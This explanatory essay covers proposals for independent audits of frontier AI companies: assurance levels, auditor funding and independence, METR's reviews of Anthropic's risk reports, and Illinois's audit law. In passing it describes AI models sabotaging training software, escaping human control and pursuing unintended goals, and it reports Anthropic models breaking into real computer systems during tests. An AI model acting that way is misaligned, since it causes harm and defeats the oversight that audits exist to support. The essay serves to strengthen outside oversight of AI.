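A compliance review can show outsiders whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would also check whether the company's other safety claims are true and whether its protections are effective. Homewood is the third of the paper's 48 authors. Each contributed significant writing, research or review to at least one section, but only Brundage, the corresponding author, necessarily endorses every claim. The paper does not specify who wrote what.

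Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that launched alongside the paper. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that it aims to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become a regular auditor. Some of the paper's other authors work for organisations that might become regular auditors, including METR and Apollo Research.

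### What an audit adds

In a frontier AI audit, an independent third party uses non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power the company used to train a model. The evaluation standards include the company's own policies, as in a compliance review, but also regulation and industry best practice. An auditor could therefore object to a weak framework even if the company had followed it perfectly.

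Assessing a company's safety framework is difficult because there are few standards to apply. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulation generally requires companies to have a safety policy but demands little of its content. For now, an auditor who wanted to criticise a framework would have to rely mostly on industry practice, which the leading companies largely set themselves.

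An audit would cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons
- unintended behaviour, from deleting a user's files to escaping human control
- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or help with self-harm

The last category is the furthest from a typical compliance review. The paper finds that companies' policies cover it only partially, and that the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not cover it at all. The authors checked their list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered every case that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This is better evidence that the list covers everyday harms than that it covers catastrophes, since an incident database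 can't include kinds of disaster that have not happened yet. The list deliberately leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

The auditor would also examine the whole company. Suppose a company sells a chatbot with good filters but writes code internally with a stronger model that has no filters and can edit the software that trains its successors. An outsider who tests only the chatbot may correctly find that it refuses dangerous requests, but won't learn whether the internal model could sabotage the training software or how easily a thief could copy it. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat a sound finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole.

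SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported on an unreleased model that Anthropic described in its August 2026 risk report. To find a model that a company had not mentioned, an auditor would look at computing hardware and governance as well as the known models. If the company could not explain what it was using a large block of its chips for, the auditor would have good reason to ask more questions.

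### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's findings. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assume significant investment.

| Level | Duration and cost | Main access | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Already |
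| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions; staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

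The levels differ most in how far the auditor must rely on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor runs standard tests and mostly accepts the company's statements, so an auditor examining the chatbot would probably never learn of the internal model unless the company mentioned it. This can reveal dangerous abilities that are easy to elicit and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork, but not whether staff act as the paperwork describes. The authors concede that some other professions would not call this an audit.

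An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. This can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results. The internal model might turn up in a computing record or an interview, but a company could probably hide it, because the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying.

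Hiding a major model becomes much harder at AAL-3. The auditor follows training runs as they happen and accounts for the company's computing power, so a large secret run should show up as missing computing power. To hide one, the company would need to tamper with the monitoring or collude with others. AAL-4 auditors try to catch even this by testing hardware for signs of tampering, inspecting sites without notice and offering rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues draw on arms control for this level, and think the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. They write in their executive summary that AAL-4 can rule out materially significant deception, but acknowledge in the body of the paper that a completely new method of evasion could still work.

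They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Both recommended levels depend on the company being broadly honest, yet one of the paper's main arguments for outside audits is that companies have commercial reasons to judge their own models too favorably. AAL-2 could catch some of the resulting bias, such as selective reporting of test results, but not a determined cover-up.

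### Who pays the auditor

Auditors, like compliance reviewers, have a reason to go easy on a company that chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues would forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but recognise that this would not be enough. They cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients.

Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are too few frontier AI companies for such a limit to work easily. An auditor with no other business would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. The authors suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

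They would prefer that companies not pay their auditors directly, and wanted progress on this by the end of 2026. The money could instead come from insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy or large customers. They are particularly interested in insurers and regulators, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But they don't recommend a specific model, because there is little evidence about how well any of them works.

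Another weakness of insurance is that an insurer's incentive covers only losses it would have to pay for, and some insurers are already excluding harm from AI. The paper acknowledges that insurance is better suited to the ordinary risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, where careful auditing is needed most. The AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard for AI, also helps to fund AVERI, and two of its staff are among the paper's authors. The paper calls for auditors to disclose this sort of interest, though the interest doesn't make the paper's argument wrong.

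Job moves and shareholdings create similar conflicts. The remedies are cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and AI companies, public registers of interests, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they audit. Many of the people who understand frontier AI well enough to audit it have worked for these companies or own shares in them, so strict rules could leave too few auditors. The authors would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. They admit that a subcontractor might then do the real work while the lead auditor is in charge only in name, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings.

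Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. The new body would inspect auditors' work and could take away their accreditation. Setting it up would require legislation, and until then Brundage and colleagues would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

### Secure access and findings that expire

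Deeper access makes leaks more likely. To reduce this risk, each team member could see only part of the material, as in a compliance review, and auditors could work on laptops that the company issues and monitors. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about what it withheld.

These precautions make the audit more difficult. Dividing sensitive material among several people makes it harder for anyone to see the whole company. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret from the company, which could otherwise train its model to pass them, but secrecy is difficult on equipment the company controls. Secure computing environments can protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

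Even a sound finding may not stay true for long. In an afternoon, a company can change a chatbot's instructions, loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool, all without changing the model the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on, and that it lapse or lose its grade when one of them changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to watch for everyday changes in the model's behaviour.

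There is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. If every small update counted, a certificate would hardly ever be valid, but if only a new model counted, a company could remove an important filter and keep its certificate. Software can sometimes detect from outside that a company has altered a model's weights, but the paper found little research on detecting changes to the model's instructions or filters. Auditors would often have to rely on the company to report those changes.

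### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. METR used redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, along with other material, to assess the company's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. The AAL-1 label seems generous, since Brundage and colleagues describe auditors at that level as running their own tests, while METR mostly examined Anthropic's evidence and reasoning.

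A year later, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but redacted nothing.

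Their best guess was that the risk was low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

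Access to the private report was therefore enough to test Anthropic's argument and notice something the public could not, but not to establish whether the report was complete or its data accurate. The verdict may also become outdated quickly, because limited capability is a weaker reason for reassurance with each stronger model.

Anthropic had recently shown that a company's own account can be incomplete. In July, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident. Preparing for an outside review had led the company to discover another incident before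 the reviewers had read anything, which supports Homewood and colleagues' view that reviews change what companies do as well as reveal it.

METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risks of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR had found only that an earlier report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion. The later finding is more useful because it gives Anthropic a specific judgement to revisit. Better access may explain the difference, though the models and the report had also changed.

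METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. This assessment is closer to the paper's idea of auditing a whole company.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this will not work because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The paper's rules on payment, shares and job moves would do little about friendships. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic is some evidence that these ties do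 not decide its findings, but it doesn't resolve the objection that Anthropic could end the arrangement.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first US state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to have a safety framework or undergo audits until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

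The required audit is closer to a compulsory compliance review. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* explains that the auditor verifies whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, that framework must cover certain subjects, including catastrophic risks, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance and the internal use of models. An auditor could therefore ask about the unreleased coding model, but emotional dependence on a chatbot would probably be out of scope. The company can still write commitments that are vague and therefore hard to break.

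Illinois went further than Brundage and colleagues by making audits compulsory. They recommended that governments first require audits of the AI they buy, and discussed a general requirement without settling on one. It is unclear whether their paper influenced the Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of that law to laws in California and New York, neither of which requires audits.

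The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results, which makes it stronger than Anthropic's voluntary commitment to a review, which the company need not publish. But the developer still hires the auditor, so the problem of payment remains. The audit requirement covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easy to check but a poor measure of danger, since a company that builds powerful models and sells almost nothing could escape the requirement. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency will enforce the law, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

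The developers also need to find qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. They warned that auditors will start to produce poor audits if demand grows faster than the supply of competent people. In Illinois, more people have about 18 months to learn the work between the signing of the law and the start of its audit requirement.
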